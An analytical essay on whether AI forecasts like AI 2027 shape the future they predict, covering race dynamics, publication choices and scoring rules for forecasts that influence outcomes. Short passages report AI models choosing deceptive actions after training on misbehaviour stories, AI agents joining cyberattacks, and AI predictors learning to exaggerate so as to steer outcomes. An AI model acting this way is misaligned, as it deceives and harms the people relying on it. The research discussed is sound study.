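The claim that companies would not have raced anyway is the weakest of the four. Kokotajlo's main defence is that companies look for reasons to do what they already want to do, and would have found other reasons without AI 2027. Revenue growth supports him. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which gives investors a better reason to invest than any scenario does. Saffron Huang replies in her conversation with Reboot that he probably underrates his own influence.

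If companies do what they want whatever anyone publishes, as his defence assumes, a warning should not slow them down either. He can answer that publication mainly informs outsiders, such as voters and legislators, who know much less than the companies do. But officials who learn that superintelligence may be near could just as easily decide to fund a race as to restrain one.

Suppose publicity for a forecast helps a laboratory buy 10% more compute than it otherwise would. At the earlier estimate of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in effective compute, this adds about 0.4 points. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the laboratory would reach a given score about 11 days sooner. To reach it six months sooner, the laboratory would need about five times as much effective compute. This rough calculation ignores the faster research that extra chips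 allow, so the true gain would be somewhat larger. Even so, a slide in an investor presentation could hardly move the date by much, though a government crash programme might.

A race can also do harm without changing when a capability arrives. If a laboratory cuts two months of safety tests because it fears a rival, it gains at most two months, but the added risk could matter far more than the time saved.

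### The argument that warnings prevent harm

Kokotajlo compares staying silent to sitting on a bus heading for a cliff and telling the other passengers not to mention it in case the driver accelerates. He thinks the best hope is to get the driver to brake. His argument assumes that people able to prevent the harm will believe the warning, know what to do about it, act when they otherwise would not have, and succeed.

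The protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used them. Governments agreed on an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, only in 1987, after British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The warning alone led to some action, but governments did much more once they could see the damage.

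Many people now believe AI is risky. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

Forecasts probably don't deserve much of the credit. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) links the concern to AI models that carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the US administration accepted a role in supervising new models only after the release of two very capable ones, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. AI 2027 may have prepared people to take these events seriously, as the 1974 warning prepared them for the ozone hole, but no known study has tested this.

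Saffron Huang mainly criticized AI 2027 for not telling readers what to do. She wanted it to show where people could change the course of events, and she reports that a friend who works in AI safety was discouraged by how depressing it was. The AI Futures Project responded 15 months later with AI 2040, which recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China and more openness from AI companies. Semafor reports that AI 2040 quickly drew criticism from people who want AI to advance faster. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

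If forecasts change decisions, the calls of 2026 to slow AI development are a natural place to look for signs of it.

| Call | What it asks for | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | An option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI | Its own warning that AI may soon improve itself |
| AI 2040, July | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 | Its authors' own forecasts |
| Open letter by AI company employees | Governments that "pace" frontier AI | Progress in automating AI research |

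Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* gives the wording of Anthropic's call, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the letter. Neither describes a call that relies on AI 2027 or any other outside forecast. Anthropic and the employees needed one less because they could see inside the companies how quickly AI was taking over research. AI 2040 does build on a published forecast, but the forecasters wrote it themselves.

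Kokotajlo also took his forecast to legislators. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that his guess was a 50% chance that AI companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He illustrated the danger with that July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about a thousand AI agents took part. If any senators changed their minds, they may have been persuaded by the forecast, the attack or both.

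By December 2026 none of this had produced binding federal limits on AI development. The accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Wiblin expects at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would then need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

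OpenAI's decision not to roll out GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest slowdown of the year, but it concerned the safety of that one model, so it is not evidence that a forecast worked. People also disagree about whether a broader slowdown would do good. Fist and colleagues favour preparing for one but are not certain its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly.

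### Text about AI as training data

Forecasts might also affect AI without persuading any human. Language models learn from text that now includes many stories and forecasts about AI turning against people. A model might learn from these that AI systems behave this way, and behave the same way itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying what the training text said about AI. They then asked each model questions in which an AI had to choose between a well-behaved action and a harmful or deceptive one. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding many synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well lowered that rate to 9%, while adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it above 45%. Further training to turn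 the models into assistants shrank these differences but did not remove them.

The fall to 9% is good evidence that text about AI can shape behaviour. The 45% is much weaker evidence that existing text has taught models to misbehave, because a model choosing at random between two actions would score 50%. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers added large numbers of documents written for the purpose, whereas AI 2027 is one text among billions. OpenAI researchers tried a similar method in 2026 and found that the good habits it taught faded quickly under reinforcement learning and did not carry over to tasks in which the AI acts on its own. Bad habits learned from text probably fade quickly too.

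These experiments concern how a model behaves and provide no evidence that writing about early AGI makes AGI arrive early. Critics who call both effects "self-fulfilling" can make the effect on AGI's arrival look better supported than it is.

This objection to AI 2027 does not trouble Kokotajlo. He told jasmi.news that a company whose AI would seize power because it had read stories about AI seizing power was building it in the wrong way, and would probably fail for some other reason. He compared the stories to raccoons living in a rocket, which the crew should remove but still should not fly in. Removing AI 2027 from training data takes little effort and is still worth doing, and he agrees that companies should do it. Alexander was sceptical too, but later awarded $5,000 to a project that plans to generate about five thousand novels in which AI goes well, in case they help.

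### Whether and how to publish

A forecaster who expects powerful AI soon can publish, delay, brief people privately, or publish a forecast that depends on what people do.

Publishing a forecast lets readers correct it. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error that readers found, according to its *About Us* page. Two outside critics found problems in its timelines model, and Lifland says the team then adjusted the model. Publishing also makes forecasters accountable, and Kokotajlo thinks fear of later criticism is one reason so few people write scenarios. But forecasters can't control what readers take from a published forecast. The team expected some readers to fixate on the year 2027, but more did so than it had anticipated.

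Delaying a forecast gives its author time to add advice. Saffron Huang would have preferred the team to hold AI 2027 back until its policy recommendations were ready. Kokotajlo replied that the recommendations would make more sense to people who already understood where AI was heading. With hindsight, waiting would have delayed publication by 15 months, and by then the scenario's dates would have needed rewriting. Kokotajlo also held back part of an earlier forecast, his 2021 scenario, which he meant to run to AGI. He "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he admits in the post by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues that introduced AI 2027.

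Stopping publication can also reveal information. When American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals, inferred that the research had become secret, and in 1942 urged Stalin to start work on a bomb. If well-known AI forecasters suddenly stopped publishing, rivals might draw a similar conclusion.

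Private briefings look like a compromise because they reach people with power without alarming the public. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes one planned for senators of both parties in September 2026, with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra among the speakers. The AI Futures Project has also run more than 30 tabletop exercises, and players have included congressional staffers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Unlike millions of website readers, a small group can ask questions and hear the uncertainties.

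But private briefings carry a greater risk of starting a race than publication does, because they reach the people able to start one and exclude the voters who might demand caution. In 1939 Albert Einstein privately warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the letter helped start the programme that produced the American bomb. A British study in 1941 probably did more to set that programme in motion.

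Secrecy also favours whoever already has the information. An investor who learns of a coming jump can buy shares before the price rises, and a laboratory can book chips before its rivals, as Nvidia reportedly did with scarce components. Insiders can also use what they know in politics. Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In one unpublished scenario, he concluded that companies a few months behind the leader would begin to call for safety rules because they no longer had a lead to protect. Only the company had this conclusion, though it would be as useful to a legislator judging whether such a call is sincere as to a company planning its lobbying.

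Kokotajlo says there are no "adults in the room", so a broad public debate is safer than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. He now wants AI companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the files that contain the trained model. This argument for openness is reasonable for forecasts about society, but less convincing for a forecast that reveals how to produce a capability jump, such as a promising training method, because rivals can copy a method much faster than governments can respond to it.

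Readers can use conditional forecasts to see what difference their actions would make. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI companies a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 if they continue as they are, and a 20% chance under a verified slowdown. If she thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, her overall figure is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%. If she published only that figure, readers wouldn't see that a slowdown could lower the chance by 30 percentage points. The figure would also go out of date if publishing it alarmed governments and made a slowdown more likely. If a slowdown became 50% likely, the overall figure would fall to 35%, while both conditional forecasts could still be right.

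This would answer Saffron Huang's objection that readers of AI 2027 could not see what to change. It is harder for the forecaster, who must estimate the effect of a policy that no government has tried. The danger of a race would also remain, because a government determined to be first would use the same two numbers to judge what it would lose by slowing down. Newspapers would probably print the 50% and leave out the condition, much as they ignored the difference between AI 2027's most likely year and its authors' medians.

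## Scoring forecasters who influence the outcome

A forecaster can improve her score by steering the outcome towards something easier to predict, even when her influence is weaker than in the earlier example, where the fixed point of 50% got the worst score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst publishes a probability p that AI chips will run short next year, and hoarding in response makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The fixed point is 60%. If she publishes 100%, the true probability is 80%, so her forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but it gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 60% would.

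| Published probability | True probability after publication | Squared gap between them | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Let q be the true probability after publication. The analyst scores (1 − p)² if chips run short and p² if they do not, so her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − 2p) + p². Substituting q = 0.3 + 0.5p gives

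0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p² = 0.30 − 0.10p

Every increase in p therefore improves her score, all the way to 100%.

The expected score also equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the table's two middle columns show these terms. The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about. The second is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face. When a forecast cannot affect q, the second term is fixed and the analyst does best by closing the gap. Here she can also reduce the second term by making a shortage more likely. Moving her forecast from 60% to 100% lowers the second term by 0.08 and raises the first by only 0.04.

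Other scoring rules have the same problem as the Brier score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the only fixed point does not get the best expected score. It also shows that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, the analyst would get her best expected score by publishing about 82%, which would make a shortage about 71% likely.

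The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. For the Brier score and a straight-line response, the best-scoring forecast p between 0% and 100% misses the true probability by the slope of the response times (p − 0.5). If the slope were 0.2 instead of 0.5, with the same fixed point of 60%, the analyst would publish about 63% and the true probability would be about 61%, a gap few people could detect. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average error of 0.10, measured as the distance between the published and true sets of probabilities.

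If a warning leads chipmakers to add supply, the slope is negative and the incentive reverses. With a slope of −0.5 and a fixed point of 60%, the analyst gets her best score by publishing 57.5%, which raises the chance of a shortage to about 61%. She softens her warning slightly because a shortage is easier to predict when fewer people try to prevent it. Her score improves by only about 0.001, but a score should not reward softening the warning at all.

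Few analysts would work any of this out, but exaggeration could spread anyway. If readers follow whoever has the best record, influential forecasters who happen to exaggerate will attract more readers than those who don't. Training could likewise favor exaggeration in an AI system that makes predictions, which is the case Oesterheld and colleagues mainly had in mind.

A specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but only for questions with two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence. The rule must also penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error.

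### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Conditional forecasts, such as the earlier pair for whether or not a government intervenes in a chip shortage, can sometimes avoid the problem. The UN's climate panel similarly forecasts temperatures for several levels of emissions.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove exactly when a causal diagram guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. The conditions must block every chain of causes from the forecast to the outcome, so that the outcome under each condition no longer depends on what the forecaster said. If one chain stays open, the diagram alone cannot guarantee a correct forecast, since people might respond along that chain in a way that always makes the forecast wrong. Unlike the 1954 theorem, this result does not assume that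 the response to a forecast is free of jumps, but it requires the forecaster to know every route by which her forecast could affect the outcome.

That requirement is hard to meet for AI compute. Suppose an analyst forecasts how fast Chinese laboratories' compute will grow next year if the United States tightens its export controls, and how fast if it does not.

| How the forecast could affect Chinese compute | Does conditioning on the US decision cut this chain? |
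|---|---|
| US officials read it and choose a different rule | Yes |
| Chinese companies read it and stockpile chips before the rule takes effect | No |
| Nvidia reads it and changes how many chips it makes for China | No |
| The Chinese government reads it and restricts purchases or supports local chipmakers | No |

Companies have stockpiled and China has restricted purchases before, though nobody has shown that a published forecast prompted either. Suppose the analyst forecasts that compute will grow 1.5-fold if controls tighten. If controls do tighten, but companies alarmed by her forecast stockpile enough to raise growth to 1.8-fold, her conditional forecast will be wrong.

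She could add conditions for the stockpile and for Chinese policy. With three possible US decisions, two sizes of stockpile and two Chinese policies, she would need 12 forecasts, and events would test only one of them. She would also need to rule out hidden causes that affect both the decision and the outcome. If US officials tighten controls because secret intelligence shows Chinese chipmaking advancing quickly, compute may then grow fast for a reason unrelated to the controls. Boeken and colleagues accept that the assumption behind their guarantee may be hard to justify in practice.

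### The option nobody chose

Even when the conditions cut every causal chain from forecast to outcome, standard scores can reward a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an example, adapted from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, that can easily be applied to export controls. Suppose officials must choose between a licensing rule and a full ban, and will pick whichever the forecaster says is more likely to achieve its aim. The forecaster knows that the licensing rule has a 50% chance of success and the ban 25%.

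| Forecast for licensing | Forecast for the ban | Rule chosen | Real chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Licensing | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Ban | 25% | 0.19 |

The lie halves the officials' chance of success, but it improves the forecaster's score because the ban's outcome is easier to predict. Her forecast for the ban is accurate, and nobody tests her forecast for licensing. Boeken and colleagues also show that some ways of choosing between options reward false forecasts even about the chosen option.

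Markets that pay forecasters for improving on the previous forecast have a related flaw. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing whether to invest in solar or wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 33%. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and she is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

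*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the fact that a decision-maker can check only the forecast for the option she chooses. The paper's solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by the chance of the choice that produced it. In the export-control example, officials might choose the rule with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other rule 5% of the time. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of her expected scores for both rules, whichever rule her forecasts favour. Honesty gives 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and the lie about licensing gives 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53, where lower is better.

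This works in theory, but officials would have to adopt the rule they think is worse one time in 20, at random. No government is likely to do that with export controls, and a promise to do it would not be believable. A company choosing between two suppliers for a small order might be willing to randomize this way.

Officials could also pay the forecaster according to whether the policy succeeds. She would then want them to choose the better rule, and Boeken and colleagues show how to add a small bonus for accuracy without weakening that incentive. The bonus must be worth less than the difference between the options' chances of success. In the example, success is 25 percentage points more likely under licensing, so a bonus worth up to 20 points could never make it worthwhile for her to push officials towards the ban. But officials would need to agree on what counts as success. They would also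 need to know roughly how much the options' chances differ, which is much of what they wanted the forecaster to tell them.

### Scoring only the gap

Since the uncertainty term causes the problem, a natural solution is to drop it and score only the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about. In the hoarding example, a forecast of 60% would then score 0 and a forecast of 100% would score 0.04, so the honest forecast would get the better score. Boeken and colleagues prove that this scoring method rewards correct forecasts whenever they exist, even if some chains of influence stay open.

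The difficulty is that nobody observes the true probability, only whether the event happened. If the same forecast applies to n separate cases and the event happens in a share r of them, Boeken and colleagues estimate the gap as

(r − p)² − r(1 − r) ÷ (n − 1)

The second part corrects for luck, which would make r differ from the true probability even if the forecast were perfect. Suppose the analyst forecasts 100% for ten similar markets and chips run short in eight. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.16 ÷ 9, or about 0.022. Over many sets of ten, such estimates would average 0.04, the correct figure.

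With a single case, n − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined. This method therefore cannot score a forecast of the world's compute in 2027, because there is only one outcome to compare it with. The requirement is stricter for conditional forecasts, because each condition has to occur at least twice under the same forecast. For example, the United States would need to tighten its controls twice and leave them alone twice, in otherwise similar circumstances.

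The estimate is correct on average with only two cases, but it needs far more to be useful. With ten cases, its typical error in the example is about 0.056, which is larger than the 0.04 gap it is meant to detect. With 100, the error falls to about 0.016. A forecaster might collect 100 cases by giving the same probability of delay to 100 data-centre projects, but the method assumes that cases are independent, and projects on the same electricity grid tend to be late together. She could also pool all her 60% forecasts on different subjects, but this would only work if publication affected each of them in the same way.

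Perdomo's result on calibrated forecasts implies that a small gap doesn't prove skill either, so the gap is better for detecting exaggeration than for ranking forecasters.

### Setting forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) makes forecasters compete, which removes their reward for steering the outcome. They all answer the same questions, and each receives her own score minus her rivals' average, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

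In the hoarding example, suppose readers follow only the famous analyst, but a little-known rival forecasts the same shortage and can foresee their reaction. If the analyst publishes 100%, the true probability is 80%, and her expected Brier score is 0.20, the best she could get from any forecast. The rival publishes 80% and gets 0.16. The analyst's forecast made the shortage easier to predict, but this helped them both equally, so she loses by 0.04 because she exaggerated. If both publish 60%, they tie.

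Hudson's main theorem, which concerns conditional forecasts, applies when there are at least two forecasters and the decision-maker believes the more hopeful forecast for each option. In the export-control example, suppose both forecasters understate the licensing rule's chances at 20%. If one of them reported the true 50% instead, officials would choose licensing, and her expected score would be 0.25 against her rival's 0.34, where lower is better. If both exaggerated the ban's chances, one could report the truth about it and win when officials chose it. In the only stable result, both forecasters are honest about the best option and officials choose it, without having to pick at random. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

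The proofs assume that the forecasters all know the true probabilities, which people forecasting AI do not. The experimental evidence comes from a toy world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, because they had learned to influence the choice. Models trained against a rival became more accurate on both measures. It is unknown whether this would hold for human forecasters with different information. A contest that rewards only first place would not work, because a forecaster who is behind would have a reason to gamble.

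Large markets offer a weaker version of the same protection. Oesterheld and colleagues find that if each trader has little influence on the market's forecast, the price settles close to a fixed point. This suggests that a crowd's forecast deserves more trust than a single famous forecaster's, at least when the concern is that forecasters might steer the outcome.

### Investments and other interests

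All of these methods assume that forecasters care only about their score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prize pays the hoarding analyst $10,000 for each point of improvement in her Brier score, and that she owns chip shares that will gain $100,000 if there is a shortage. By publishing 100% instead of 60%, she makes a shortage 20 percentage points more likely. This raises her expected gain on the shares by $20,000 and her expected prize money by $400. No plausible prize for accuracy would outweigh a position of that size.

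Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, studied experts who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs, and found that they usually have a reason to misreport. He proposed paying them compensation that cancels the stake, so that an ordinary scoring rule rewards honest forecasts again. To set the compensation, the payer has to know exactly what the expert stands to gain. His model also assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, so it does not cover experts whose forecasts change the outcome by changing the decision.

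Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is the clearest case of an AI forecaster having a financial stake in his forecasts. An investor who publishes a forecast can sell when it moves the price, and so profit long before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. A useful disclosure would therefore include the direction and rough size of the forecaster's holdings, and whether he will keep them for some months after publishing. A general notice that he "may hold positions" would not help readers much.

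Companies and campaigners also have a stake in what they forecast. Anthropic raises money partly on the expectation of powerful AI, and Nvidia gains when customers fear a shortage. The AI Futures Project recommends delaying superintelligence, so it has a reason to want readers alarmed. These interests do not show that the forecasts are dishonest, but a stake in a policy can distort a forecast just as a stake in a share price can, and it is harder to quantify.

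### Tests for AI forecasters

The formal remedies require repeated cases, random decisions or matched rivals, which AI forecasters seldom have. Simpler checks can address some of the same problems.

The most useful approach would be to keep some forecasts secret. A forecaster could write 40 dated forecasts, deposit them with somebody independent, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to publish it now or after the outcome is known. Nobody can react to a sealed forecast, so the ordinary Brier score is fair for the sealed group. If the published forecasts do noticeably better or worse than the sealed ones, publication may be the reason. The method borrows random choice from Chen and colleagues but applies it to publication, which is much easier to randomise than government policy. About twenty forecasts in each group would still be weak evidence, because errors from the same year are correlated.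 Sealing a warning that might save lives would also be wrong, so the method suits routine questions such as chip shipments and test scores.

Before publishing a forecast, the analyst can record two figures, one for what would happen if nobody read it and one for what she expects after publication. Nobody can check the first figure directly, but recording it commits her to a claim about her own influence, so she cannot invent one later to explain a miss. She should also say which readers she expects to react and how.

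Short forecast periods limit a forecast's influence on the outcome when the quantity cannot change quickly. Boeken and colleagues point to a study of Covid-19 forecasts that kept to short periods because new public health measures would not have had time to alter the numbers. A forecast of next quarter's AI chip sales can hardly affect those sales, because most of the chips are already in packaging, but a forecast of next quarter's orders can affect how many are placed.

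Comparing forecasters with a simple trend is a good test of skill, but it does not prevent them from steering the outcome, because a trend line cannot adjust as a rival forecaster would. If the trend gives a 50% chance of a shortage, its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. The hoarding analyst beats that score by an average of 0.01 if she publishes 60% and 0.05 if she publishes 100%.

Dean's compute forecast of April 2025 illustrates these checks. It was dated and gave a figure for each year. It came too late for chipmakers to add much capacity in response during 2025, so his error for that year is an ordinary forecasting error. The 2027 figure had time to affect investment. Dean took the growth of chipmakers' capacity as an input, so he in effect assumed that they would not react to his forecast. That seems reasonable, because TSMC had far better information from its own customers.

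Dean's forecast for 2025 appears less accurate than a simple trend. On his figures, production grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. Extending that rate gives 12.5 million H100e for 2025, which is closer to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 13 million than his forecast of 11 million. But one year is weak evidence, and a trend through two points is easy to choose with hindsight. Epoch AI puts growth during 2023 at about sixfold, so a trend that included that year would have been much steeper. The comparison for 2026 can be fixed in advance, with the 2.5-fold trend giving about 31 million H100e and Dean forecasting 25 million.

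Epoch AI's chip estimates also provide an independent way to grade forecasts. This matters because forecasters who grade themselves, as the AI 2027 team did, choose how to average the results. Finally, a forecast of 100 million H100e is good news for chipmakers' shareholders, so anyone publishing such a forecast should disclose their holdings, even if they have none.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

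A warning that prevents the event it predicts can look like a false alarm. But if forecasters could excuse every miss by claiming they had prevented the event, nobody could ever prove them wrong.

An invented example shows how much credit such a warning deserves. An analyst warns of a chip shortage. If her warning is well founded, the chance of a shortage is 80% if chipmakers do nothing, 40% if they add some capacity and 10% if they add a lot. If it is a false alarm, the chance is 10% whatever they do. An observer initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, and then no shortage occurs.

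| What chipmakers did | Chance of no shortage if she was right | Chance of no shortage if it was a false alarm | Observer's new probability that she was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Added some capacity | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Added a lot of capacity | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose a forecaster warns of a chip shortage and none occurs. If chipmakers did nothing, the miss counts heavily against her. If they did enough to prevent a shortage, the observer has learned nothing about whether she was right, and should leave the warning out of her record unless there is separate evidence that the danger was real. This assumes that chipmakers acted because of the warning. If they acted on better information of their own, that would be some evidence that she was right.

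Such evidence can come from places or periods in which nobody acted. The warning about the ozone layer deserves full credit because scientists measured the damage before most governments restricted the gases. Warnings about the millennium bug are harder to score. Many governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers failing on 1 January 2000, and few computers failed. But some countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that the most alarming warnings were exaggerated. Those countries may, however, have benefited from software that others had repaired.

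Forecasters need to say in advance what action would avert the event, who would have to take it and how far it would lower the probability, so that they can't use prevention as an excuse for a wrong forecast. Somebody else should then judge whether the action was taken. If none of a forecaster's ten warnings comes true and the action she named was taken in only three cases, the other seven count against her.

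Kokotajlo's Senate forecast, a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, would benefit from this treatment. Its Brier score will be 0.25 either way, but it can still be usefully compared with another forecaster's. If automation has not arrived by then and nobody has slowed AI development, the result will favour a sceptic who gave it a 10% chance over Kokotajlo by odds of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If governments have imposed a verified slowdown, the result will be much weaker evidence about who was right. Anyone who wants to use the forecast as a test should therefore agree now on what would count as a slowdown. One company holding back one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, probably should not count.
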